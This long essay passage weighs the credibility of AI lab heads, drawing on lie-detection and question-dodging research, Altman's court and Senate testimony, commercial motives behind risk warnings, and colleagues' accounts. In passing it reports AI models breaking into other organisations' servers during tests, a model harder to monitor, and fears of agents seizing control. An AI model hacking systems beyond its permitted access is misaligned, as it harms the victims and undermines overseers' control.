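*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) considers whether these results arise because people look for the wrong signs or because there are hardly any right signs to look for. Both explanations are partly true. Levine (2018) writes that people across cultures, religions and languages believe that liars avoid looking at their listeners. Yet when psychologists examined 158 possible signs of lying, most had no connection with it, and the rest were generally weak. Better training in body language can't help much if liars and honest people behave almost alike.

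Hearing a speaker helps judges more than seeing him. Judges who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time, barely better than guessing, and those who saw only the face did no better. Judges who read a transcript did better than that, and about as well as those who both saw and heard the speaker. Someone who reads a lab head's answer therefore seems to lose little or nothing by not seeing him give it, and can also reread the question.

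### Answers to a different question

A speaker can mislead people without saying anything false by answering a question that nobody asked. Rogers and Norton, in *The Artful Dodger* (2011), showed 333 people a four-minute clip of a mock political debate. The second speaker always gave the same answer, about the need for universal health care, but the moderator asked him about health care in some versions and illegal drug use in others. Viewers then tried to pick out the question he had been asked from four options, so about a quarter would have been right by guessing.

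Among viewers who received no instructions, 88% remembered the question when the speaker answered it, but only 39% did when he dodged it. Rogers and Norton told another group to pay attention to whether they liked the speakers, and 25% remembered the dodged question. The difference between 39% and 25% could be chance, which suggests that people judge whether they like a speaker by default. In a third group, told to watch for whether the speakers answered the question, 69% remembered it. The dodge wasn't subtle, since 94% of a separate group who only read the answer could tell that it belonged with a question about health care.

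This is a problem for ubiquitous discrimination, because ordinary social sense directs a listener's attention to the person speaking. In this experiment, listeners who concentrated on the person were the worst at noticing what he had left unanswered. Following politics may not help, since people who had voted in the 2008 presidential election missed the dodge as often as people who hadn't.

Listeners do notice crude dodges. In a second experiment with 243 people, Rogers and Norton had the speaker give his health care answer to a question about the War on Terror. This time 70% remembered the question, and listeners rated him lower. He averaged 2.75 on a six-point scale that combined trust, liking, honesty and ability, against 3.28 for the speaker who dodged the question about drugs and 3.46 for the one who answered properly. The difference between the last two could be chance. So a speaker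 who moves to a related subject can avoid a lower rating.

When Rogers and Norton kept the text of the question on the screen while the speaker talked, 88% of viewers remembered the dodged question, compared with 39% without the text. Some broadcasters do this in election debates, and viewers at home can get much the same benefit by writing the question down. But Rogers and Norton warn that captions as vague as "the economy" could make a dodge easier, because almost any answer would seem to fit.

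### Confident speakers and awkward ones

Rogers and Norton also tested a version in which the speaker answered the health care question in the same words as before, but with added pauses, "um"s and "uh"s. Viewers rated him 2.78, compared with 3.24 for the speaker who fluently answered the wrong question. Poor delivery might lower all four ratings in the scale, including honesty, even when the content is the same.

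Hartwig and Bond found a similar pattern across 153 groups of judges. Seeming incompetent correlated strongly with being judged a liar (r = 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Listeners who go by manner may therefore treat honesty and competence as the same thing. They would judge a researcher who stumbles over an explanation to be less honest and less competent, even though stumbling is weak evidence about either.

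Honest speakers who are nervous or shy, or who look away while they think, are most at risk of being disbelieved because they resemble the popular picture of a liar. People speaking a second language are probably at risk too. Rogers and Norton didn't test such speakers, but they added the same pauses and fillers that people produce when searching for a word in a foreign language. The same listening habits help trained speakers. When experimenters gave speakers time to prepare, judges found their lies slightly harder to detect and their statements more believable. The heads of large companies rehearse for interviews and hear the same questions repeatedly, so they should benefit more than most.

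A speaker's confidence doesn't help listeners decide who is right. In *Sam Altman says trust me*, Gary Marcus (2026), an AI researcher and well-known skeptic, describes three clips that the BBC played before interviewing him. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, offered reassurance, while Senator Bernie Sanders said that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Marcus thought all three spoke "with perfect conviction" and none was credible. A viewer who relied on conviction would have had to believe both the reassurances and the warning.

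Listeners might correct for this later by trusting a confident speaker less once he turns out to be wrong. Rogers and Norton's experiments can't show whether they do, because the viewers never learned whether the claims about health care were true. Even if they do, the correction would come too late for a question such as whether an AI system will stay under control, if listeners have to decide before anybody knows the outcome.

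### The pause after "feel"

Marcus singles out Altman's clip for a long pause after the word "feel", which came as Altman was explaining why the world should trust OpenAI to do the right thing. Marcus writes that Altman was working out how to "bullshit his way to the end of his sentence". Somebody who agrees with Marcus about Altman will probably find the pause damning. But Marcus had just complained that all three men spoke with perfect conviction, so he counts both conviction and hesitation against Altman, and neither can then be evidence that Altman was misleading listeners.

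A pause like that can have innocent explanations. The chief executive of a company under investigation has reason to choose his words carefully, and "why should people trust you?" is hard to answer without sounding vain or guilty. Altman must also have expected the question. Marcus himself recalls that a Bloomberg reporter asked Altman the same thing in an interview three years earlier, and he replied that people shouldn't. Someone planning a dishonest answer would have had plenty of time to polish it, and Rogers and Norton's results suggest that a smooth evasion would have made a better impression than a pause.

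Altman's statement was also an odd target for lie detection. The experiments concern statements that the speaker knows to be true or false, but nobody can know yet whether a company will behave well in the future. At most, the pause might show that Altman doubted what he was saying.

A viewer who starts with a suspicion of 30% and gives the pause the same weight as an average impression of lying should end at about 34.5%. Marcus started much higher. He says that after watching Altman for years he has "zero confidence" that Altman would choose to do the right thing. For someone who is already 90% sure, the pause adds less than two percentage points, so nearly all of his confidence came from before the pause.

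Marcus offers better evidence than Altman's pause in the same article. He says that OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra even though it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Readers can look for documents on that claim whether or not Altman paused.

### "I believe so"

On 12 May 2026 Altman testified in a federal court in Oakland, California, where Elon Musk was suing him and OpenAI over OpenAI's conversion from a charity into a business. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began his cross-examination by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman replied, "I believe so." According to Futurism, when Molo asked if he didn't know, Altman said, "I'll just amend my answer to yes."

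Reporters in the courtroom described Altman's manner differently. Courthouse News wrote that he answered "calmly". The Mendocino Voice, a local news site, reported that he answered "I think so" after a pause. Quartz (2026) reported that he quickly revised his answer to an unqualified yes. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* called him "meek" and said that he often struggled to answer the allegations. These could all be fair descriptions of the same day, but they would give readers quite different impressions of his honesty.

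Engadget found Musk, who runs a rival AI company, "combative and testy." He complained that OpenAI's lawyer was asking questions designed to trick him. Listeners can take Altman's meekness or Musk's temper for guilt if they dislike the man, but an honest witness might behave either way under hostile questioning.

Altman's words are more useful than his manner. Although "I believe so" sounds evasive, it hardly counts against him and may even count slightly in his favour. Nobody is completely trustworthy, so a careful person might well hesitate to swear that he was, while a practised liar could simply say yes. Altman's correction to an unqualified yes raises a small problem. Courthouse News reports that when Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there had been some time in his life when he hadn't. That answer is believable, but it is hard to reconcile with his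 claim to be completely trustworthy.

Molo then asked whether Altman had misled people in business. The German broadcaster DW reports that Altman replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." This is the kind of dodge Rogers and Norton studied, because it answers a closely related question about his character. Molo said, "That's not my question," and asked again. Altman answered, "I do not think so." Repeating the question reminded the jury what Molo had asked, as the on-screen text did for viewers in the experiment.

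The transcript shows that Altman's first reply didn't answer the question, but that doesn't mean he had misled anybody. An honest executive who expects to be quoted in a headline may avoid a flat denial, because an opponent could then search twenty years of business for a single exception. Altman's second reply was a soft denial, and Fortune (2026) reports that he rejected the testimony of others who had portrayed him as dishonest.

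Bond and DePaulo point out that American judges tell jurors to consider a witness's manner when deciding whether to believe him. The Oakland jury found for Altman because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't show whether the jurors believed Altman.

### "I have no equity in OpenAI"

Altman had faced a simpler question about himself on 16 May 2023, when he testified about AI to a US Senate subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked him for proposals, and Altman suggested an agency to license the most powerful systems. Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer such rules, and Altman said, "I love my current job." Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* shows that Kennedy replied "Cool" and moved on. Here too, Altman answered a different question, but the dodge was harmless because he was politely declining a job that did not yet exist. A listener who took every dodge as a sign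 of guilt would have misjudged him.

Kennedy then asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied, "I get paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy seemed surprised and told him he needed a lawyer or an agent. Altman said he was doing the work because he loved it.

As far as anybody has shown, Altman's statement about equity was true. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms*, reporting on the 2026 trial, says he holds no direct equity in the company. But he did have an indirect interest through Y Combinator, a firm that invests in young companies, which he had led as president and which owned part of OpenAI. Marcus wrote in December 2023 that Altman's answer had been "only half the truth" because he owned a stake in Y Combinator, which Marcus thought might be worth tens of millions of dollars to him. Gruber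 (2026), a technology blogger who quotes the passage, heard from an unnamed source that Y Combinator owns about 0.6% of OpenAI. At a valuation of $852 billion, that would be worth over $5 billion, but the percentage doesn't show how much of it belongs to Altman.

The matter came up again at the trial, where Molo put it to Altman that he hadn't told the Senate about his interest through a Y Combinator fund, according to AIChief, a site that covers AI news. Rude Vulture, another minor outlet, reports that testimony confirmed the interest and that a witness said the Y Combinator holding had been on OpenAI's website "for as long as I can remember". If so, Altman wasn't keeping it secret, although the senators would have had to look it up.

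Viewers could not have learned any of this from Altman's manner. A person who says something literally true but leaves out a relevant fact has no false statement to feel nervous about. Marcus was a witness at the same hearing and sat much closer to Altman than the television audience did, but he says he learned of the indirect stake later, after "poking around".

Kennedy asked Altman about making money, and Altman answered about his pay and his equity in one company. A careful reader of the transcript could have seen, more easily than a viewer, that the answer was narrower than the question. But the reader couldn't have told whether the difference mattered without an ownership record or someone who knew one existed. The Indian Express cites a Forbes estimate that by 2026 Altman was worth $4 billion, mostly from investments in other companies before and during his time at OpenAI.

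Whether Altman meant to mislead the senators is harder to say. Most people who hear that a chief executive has no equity will assume that he gains nothing when the company's value rises, and his remark about love encouraged that assumption. But "equity" usually means shares held directly, and he may not have thought of a fund he had left behind as a stake in OpenAI. Marcus thinks he must have been aware of it. Kennedy could have removed the ambiguity by asking whether Altman had any direct or indirect financial interest in OpenAI, because a "no" would have been false.

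## What does a commercial interest say about a warning or a reassurance?

Senator Kennedy asked Altman about money to find out whether Altman had a stake in what he was telling the Senate. By 2026 people were asking the same question about the heads of frontier labs in general, because OpenAI and Anthropic were warning the public about their own products while preparing to sell shares.

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote about recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems design and train their successors with little human help. Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic called this plausible but uncertain and warned of a "loss of control", while OpenAI predicted it by March 2028 and treated it as a goal. Both suggested that the industry might need an international way to slow down together. Each had also announced in early June that it had filed a preliminary application to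 list on the stock market.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could seize control of the internet if companies didn't spend more time on safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that development should be "slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). In July, OpenAI had revealed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests.

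Anthropic listed in New York on 19 November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, in the largest share sale on record. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that its seven founders sold more than 23 million shares of their own. At the offer price of $83 a share, those shares would have brought in about $1.9 billion.

### The charge of self-interest

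Well before the share sale, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Amodei of making headlines out of the most sensational version of each concern. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as saying on a podcast in May 2025, "I think that there is an agenda here that people should be concerned about." That October he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, for example by getting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Yann LeCun has made similar arguments, according to Daily Sabah.

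Gary Marcus suspects a different aim. He told reporters in June that the labs' talk of a possible slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to address the public backlash against AI. So Sacks thinks the companies want to frighten people, while Marcus thinks they want to calm them. Both could be right about different audiences, but a listener should be wary of a motive that explains opposite intentions equally well.

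Other critics say the warnings distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that people were once again talking about extinction while neglecting the use of AI in war, where "these systems are already used to kill people". Her remark appears in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story about what the companies stand to gain. Her complaint would hold even if every warning were true and sincere, because it is about public attention.

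An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed out that OpenAI had recently paused the training of its most advanced models. Bourgeois's reply is stronger because a pause delays products, while anybody can call for regulation for years without giving up much. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not list in 2026, which he called an unwise time to do it, according to ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*, an Israeli news report. That weakens the share-sale charge against OpenAI only somewhat, because private investors also need persuading and OpenAI may list as early as 2027.

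### Scott Alexander's rebuttal

In October 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, called all these stories of corporate plots "clearly false". He gave three reasons: experts with no ties to the big companies are just as concerned, the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

Alexander supports his claim about unaffiliated experts with the AI Impacts survey, in which about half the researchers put the risk at 10% or more and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. The survey shows that many outsiders are worried, but not that they are as worried as the labs, because it probably included few people from frontier labs. In Field's much smaller survey, which does allow a comparison, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that others overstate catastrophic risks. One would expect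 the opposite if the warnings were an industry plot, though Field's industry respondents were not the heads of labs.

Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun and now campaign about the dangers of AI. He says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. This is a slip, because he has just said that Hinton left Google in 2023 to campaign. If anything, warnings from people who resigned to give them, some of whom gave up a lot of money, are better evidence than warnings from people who never had a job to lose. LeCun isn't worried, and Alexander notes that he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

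Even with these corrections, the views of unaffiliated experts refute the idea that companies invented the danger to sell shares. They also make the executives' statements rather unimportant, because a listener could ignore everything Amodei and Altman have said about extinction and still know that the field is divided.

Alexander's evidence about the leaders' past is better than his survey evidence. He links to a 62-page debate from October 2013 about the dangers of superintelligence. Amodei took part in it before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in the technology industry. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an ordinary OpenAI employee, Amodei talked about getting AI organisations to cooperate so that competition would not push safety aside. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat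 to the continued existence of humanity". Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014.

Nobody could have made up a fear in 2013 to support a share sale in 2026. Someone might keep repeating a belief they no longer hold, but these records still make it much more likely that the warnings are sincere. They don't make the warnings much more likely to be true, because people who thought AI would be immensely powerful were more likely to start AI companies than people who thought it was a fad. It isn't surprising that their founders also think AI could be immensely dangerous.

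The old records match the new warnings about the danger, but match less well on what to do about it. In 2023 Amodei urged the Senate to regulate and test AI models, which supports the Anthropic spokesperson's reply. But Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Amodei said he hadn't thought slowing down made much sense when others proposed it that year, because the models then were too weak to act coherently on their own or to deceive people to any great extent. He now calls the situation "totally different". An honest person could well change his mind after a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' computers, but a person who wanted to look responsible two months before a share sale might say the same thing, so the timing doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

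Altman has been less consistent about remedies. In 2015 he wanted governments to regulate superhuman AI, and hoped that this would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". According to Hong's Fortune article *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (2026), he argued that regulation would hinder AI companies before he came round to Amodei's position. In an interview with Politico in October 2026 he favoured a "lighter touch" and said that the world should accept some bad things happening in return for the benefits of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). He may have believed throughout that AI is dangerous. But someone who founds an AI company can easily count it among the good guys that regulation should speed up.

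The claim that a plot would be incredibly dumb is the weakest part of the rebuttal, because people sometimes do dumb things. The evidence is also mixed. The warnings haven't produced the rules that the companies asked for, and Trump dismissed the risks to humanity as a "HOAX". In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, the former Republican congressman Adam Kinzinger blames the industry's frightening predictions for much of the public anger about data centres, and thinks that after two years of alarming the public the industry had no right to be surprised.

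On the other hand, Anthropic sold its shares at $83 despite the warnings, above the $70 to $78 it had first asked for (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). Nobody knows what the price would have been without the warnings. Sacks's account of capture also has a gap. In August 2026 he predicted that the agency Amodei wanted would be a "DMV for AI", with models waiting years for tests, but Anthropic's models would have to wait too. Anthropic would benefit only if the delay hurt smaller rivals more, which is possible, since a rich company can pay for lawyers and test engineers while it waits.

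### Sincere beliefs that pay

Alexander rebuts a stronger charge than the one Sacks first made. In the May 2025 podcast, Sacks said that losing control of superintelligence and widespread job losses were "legitimate things to worry about", but that Anthropic was hyping them beyond the evidence. Amodei's 2013 debate shows that he didn't make up the danger, but not whether he exaggerates it now or why he recommends one remedy over another.

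Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, thinks many of the labs' views on safety are "very genuinely held" and also commercially useful. In an interview for Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he points to the threat from cheaper rivals. Many of these are open-weight models, which customers can download, modify and run on their own computers, and many come from China. A September report from Mozilla estimated that they were just over four months behind the leading closed American models. A lab facing such competition would gain from strict rules for everybody, whatever it believed about extinction.

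If a belief can be both sincere and profitable, a listener can learn more from the remedy a speaker proposes than from asking whether the speaker is sincere. Whether a future AI system would escape control is esoteric, in Goldman's sense, but anybody can look up who would have to follow a proposed rule, who would enforce it and who would pay.

Some of the details support the critics. The pause that Anthropic proposed in June would have applied only if no competitor used it to get ahead, a condition that Daily Sabah calls nearly impossible to meet soon. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* makes a similar point about Amodei's September essay, whose limits depend on the whole industry acting together. Anthropic had already loosened its own safety policy in February. A company may have a good reason not to slow down alone, because a less careful rival could take the lead, but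 continuing is also the option that costs the company least.

Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work permanently inside the labs. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, objects that the evaluators he favours have ties to Anthropic. It says that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gets part of its money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. METR says that it takes no money from AI companies. The connection doesn't show that METR has ever softened a finding, but it would be a good reason to have several evaluators and to let someone other than the labs choose them.

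Other details would restrict Anthropic itself. At the end of November, after the share sale, Amodei published a second essay with five principles for legislation. Under them, according to Hot Air's hostile commentary *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the government could block a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it. A company that cared only about keeping small rivals out of the market would have little reason to offer the government control over its own laboratory. The essay is also weak evidence against the idea that the warnings were marketing for the sale, because they continued after it. But the founders still hold most of their shares, so they have an interest in the price.

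Sacks proposed his own test in a post on X on 13 September. He told Amodei and Altman to slow down by themselves and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes the post at length. Altman in effect replied that night, saying, according to ynet, that companies shouldn't wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules, though they would need Washington's help with other countries. OpenAI had already halted much of its development work for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

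The companies have done at least part of what Sacks asked. But he had also written that slowing down would be "simply good business" after the Hugging Face episode, since customers want predictable products and a damaging cyberattack could bring huge lawsuits. On that view, his test isn't much use to a listener, because not slowing down would show that the companies were insincere, but slowing down wouldn't show that they were sincere. Sacks is probably right, though, that the companies had commercial reasons for some of the delay.

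### A statement the speaker would make anyway

The likelihood ratio shows how a speaker's stake affects the value of a warning. The figures below are invented for illustration. Suppose a listener thinks some danger has a 10% chance of being serious, and then hears one of three speakers warn about it.

| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is serious | Chance of warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new probability |
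|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain or lose | 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% |
| Gains from alarm | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| Loses from alarm | 40% | 2% | 20 | 69% |

A speaker who gains from alarm would give the warning almost regardless of whether the danger was real, so it should hardly change the listener's estimate. Discovering the speaker's stake justifies only a return to the 10% estimate the listener held before the warning, though people often conclude from it that the claim is false. To go below 10%, they would need evidence against the danger itself.

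Alexander and Sacks disagree largely about which row lab heads belong in. Sacks thinks they gain from alarm. Alexander thinks they gain nothing, or lose, since few companies increase sales by saying their product might kill their customers. Investors and regulators may respond differently from customers, so a lab head could belong in both rows. A listener who can't decide between the rows should use a likelihood ratio somewhere between the two, and so change their estimate of the risk a little.

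More specific statements are easier to judge. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI itself had said GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor, which was Marcus's complaint. This admission deserves more weight than the company's broad warnings, because general talk of superhuman power may impress buyers, but a particular defect in the product on sale doesn't.

### Jensen Huang's zero

In a September 2026 interview with CBS News, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of the year 2030, "There is 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world." He was answering Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and had written that AI developers believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Nvidia makes the chips that most AI companies depend on, and CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings* put the company's market value at $5.3 trillion.

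A slowdown in AI would mean fewer orders for chips, so the head of Nvidia had an obvious reason to reassure people, and he would probably have done so whether or not the danger was real. If "reassure" replaces "warn" in the table, he is in the same position as a lab head who gains from alarm, so a listener who started at 10% should still be very close to 10% after hearing him.

The interviewer asked Huang why Americans should trust him, given his company's incentives. He replied, "Our company's success is directly connected to the safe deployment of products and services." The reply has some merit, because a disaster would be bad for Nvidia. But Amodei and Altman could say the same about their companies. This year's chip sales also depend on this year's orders, while any catastrophe would come later and ruin everyone.

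Huang was less generous about the motives of the people who disagreed with him. He said that their claims made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", but that he didn't know what those motives were. He suggested that the labs wanted to escape the liability laws that already apply to them. Hong reports both remarks. Not understanding why people believe something is poor evidence that they don't believe it. Alexander's records from 2013 and 2015 also give fairly good evidence that Amodei and Altman did believe their claims.

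Huang's record can't help him in the same way. He had been making similar complaints since at least January, when he said on a podcast that "doomer" narratives were harmful and hinted at regulatory capture, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has a problem*. But he had led Nvidia for decades by then, so there are no statements from before he had a stake to compare with these.

A few weeks before the CBS interview, Huang was on stage at a conference when Trump telephoned and invited him to call fears about AI a hoax. He declined, and said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, saw the CBS remarks as a hardening of his position, but noted that only an excerpt of the interview was available. In the full interview he said that the industry should go "as fast as we can,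 but not faster than we should", so his views may have changed less than the excerpt implied. His advice to pause deserves more weight than the 0% because pausing costs a chipmaker money.

Huang's 0% would be odd even from somebody with no stake, since nobody can have evidence that rules out an event completely. He more plausibly meant it as an emphatic "not by 2030", and many people who think AI is dangerous would agree with him about the date. Huang has since left Nvidia. If he keeps his view and no longer owns shares in the company, his view will be slightly stronger evidence than before.

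Regulatory capture may involve reassurance more often than warnings, so a listener who associates the term only with calls for regulation may miss the more common kind. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how large AI companies and governments shape regulation. They found that the arguments used most often to justify capture were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Huang and Sacks make similar arguments, while the labs argue the opposite in their warnings. The finding depends on what Birhane and colleagues counted as capture, and it can't show how often people make these arguments honestly.

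### How much a stake distorts

The best measurements of how a financial stake affects research findings come from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded by others. The sponsored studies were about 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked and about 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. Standard assessments of trial quality didn't explain the difference. Sponsors may have influenced choices that those assessments miss, such as which treatment to compare the drug with and which results to publish.

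A ratio of 1.27 is large enough to matter to patients but smaller than many cynics would guess. If the sponsored and unsponsored studies were otherwise comparable, about four in five of the favourable sponsored results (1 divided by 1.27) would have been favourable without sponsorship. Discarding every sponsored trial would therefore lose a lot of good evidence.

Commercial interests probably distort claims about AI catastrophe more than they distort drug trials. A drug company has to test its drug on real patients, usually under a protocol that others can inspect, and a bad drug sometimes fails whatever the sponsor does. An executive making claims about AI in 2030 faces no such test. There seems to be no review of AI research as systematic as the Cochrane review, so the size of the effect there is a guess.

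*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, 2005) tested whether telling listeners about the stake solves the problem. Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a better look suggested a value to them. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Some of the participants whose advisers earned more for high estimates were told so.

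Advisers with an incentive to push the estimate up suggested about $20 on average when participants didn't know about the incentive, compared with about $16.50 from advisers who earned more for accuracy. When participants did know, the suggestions rose to about $24. These participants discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates ended up higher than those of participants who didn't know. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and that they feel freer to mislead people who have been warned.

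The experiment was about coins in a jar, a much lower-stakes subject than extinction, and its advisers had no reputation to protect. But Altman and Huang are widely known to run companies that profit from AI. If the experiment is any guide, people who know this adjust for it too little while believing they have adjusted enough, and the speakers may be bolder because their interest is public. The Anthropic founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares is a different remedy from disclosure because it would shrink their stake. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that the founders are worth more than $20 billion each, so each would still keep about $4 billion.

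### Whom the public trusts

A Pew Research Center report of April 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, found that 59% of U.S. adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Among the AI experts Pew surveyed, the figures were only slightly lower, at 55% for companies and 53% for the government, although some of these experts presumably worked for such companies.

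People trust university scientists more. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, asked Americans whom they trusted to develop AI. University researchers and the US military ranked highest, each with the confidence of about half the public. That survey dates from 2018, before most people had used a chatbot, but the order resembles the one in the British poll of 2001, where scientists were far ahead of business leaders. People seem to trust speakers by category, such as scientist or business leader, and these categories are getting harder to apply. Hinton was a professor and a Google employee, and LeCun has been a professor, a Meta executive and the head of his own company.

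Party loyalty affects trust in the government more clearly. In another Pew survey in 2025, just over half of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with just over a third of Democrats. Trump was president and opposed most new rules, so the difference probably reflects opinions of him more than opinions of any regulation. Party loyalty can also affect whose financial stake people notice. A Republican who hears Sacks call the warnings a bid for regulatory capture may never ask what a venture capitalist gains from light rules. A Democrat who distrusts Huang because he sells chips may not be as suspicious of Amodei for owning shares.

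## What does the testimony of colleagues add about the heads of AI labs?

A colleague can judge the head of an AI lab better than a television viewer can. Someone who has worked for a chief executive for years has heard his promises, has seen whether he kept them, and can compare what he told different people. This ability is local discrimination, which the farmers near Sellafield also had. The public record of what colleagues think is fullest for Sam Altman, because OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023 over concerns about his candour and several of his former colleagues testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit in 2026.

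### The dismissal and the memo

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors removed Altman as chief executive. Fortune's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO* (2023) quotes their explanation that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which they said had hindered its work. They gave no example. In the same announcement OpenAI praised Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the directors made interim chief executive. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman, and he resigned within hours, apparently out of solidarity with Altman.

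The dismissal lasted less than a week. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, most of the staff signed a letter supporting him, and many threatened to leave. The board gave in and reinstated him.

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was then its chief scientist and a director, had prepared the case against Altman. In a sworn deposition on 1 October 2025, part of which is online as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he testified that he had taken his concerns to three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman.

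Sutskever sent the memo using a form of disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Altman therefore had no chance to correct any mistakes in it.

Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, but waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he testified at the trial that he had also discussed the removal with Murati "for a long time". Someone who spends a year gathering evidence against his boss will probably collect the incidents that fit and overlook the ones that don't, but he will also have seen far more than anybody outside the company.

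### Murati, Toner and The New Yorker

The jury in Musk's lawsuit watched Murati's video deposition in May 2026. A lawyer asked her whether, by the autumn of 2023, she thought Altman was honest. She paused for a long time and said, "Not always," according to The Straits Times' *Musk’s failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*. She agreed that he had undermined her and set other executives against one another.

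Murati also said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models for safety before release (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*, citing The Verge). When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. This is probably the most useful accusation in the record, because members of the legal team could say whether they had cleared the model. Murati's answer doesn't rule out that Altman might have misunderstood the legal team, though.

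A private memo that Murati wrote to Altman in September 2022 partly supports her. It said that constant panic about projects and people caused "chaos and churn". She wrote it only for him, more than a year before the dismissal, so she can't have been trying to impress the board or help a rival company. However, the published passages describe bad management, not dishonesty.

Toner testified that Altman's dismissal had no single cause. Fortune quotes her as describing a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. She said that one starting point was Sutskever coming to her with his concerns.

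In April 2026 The New Yorker published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They had worked on it for over a year, interviewed more than a hundred people close to Altman, and spoken to Altman many times. They discuss the results with the magazine's editor, David Remnick, in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*.

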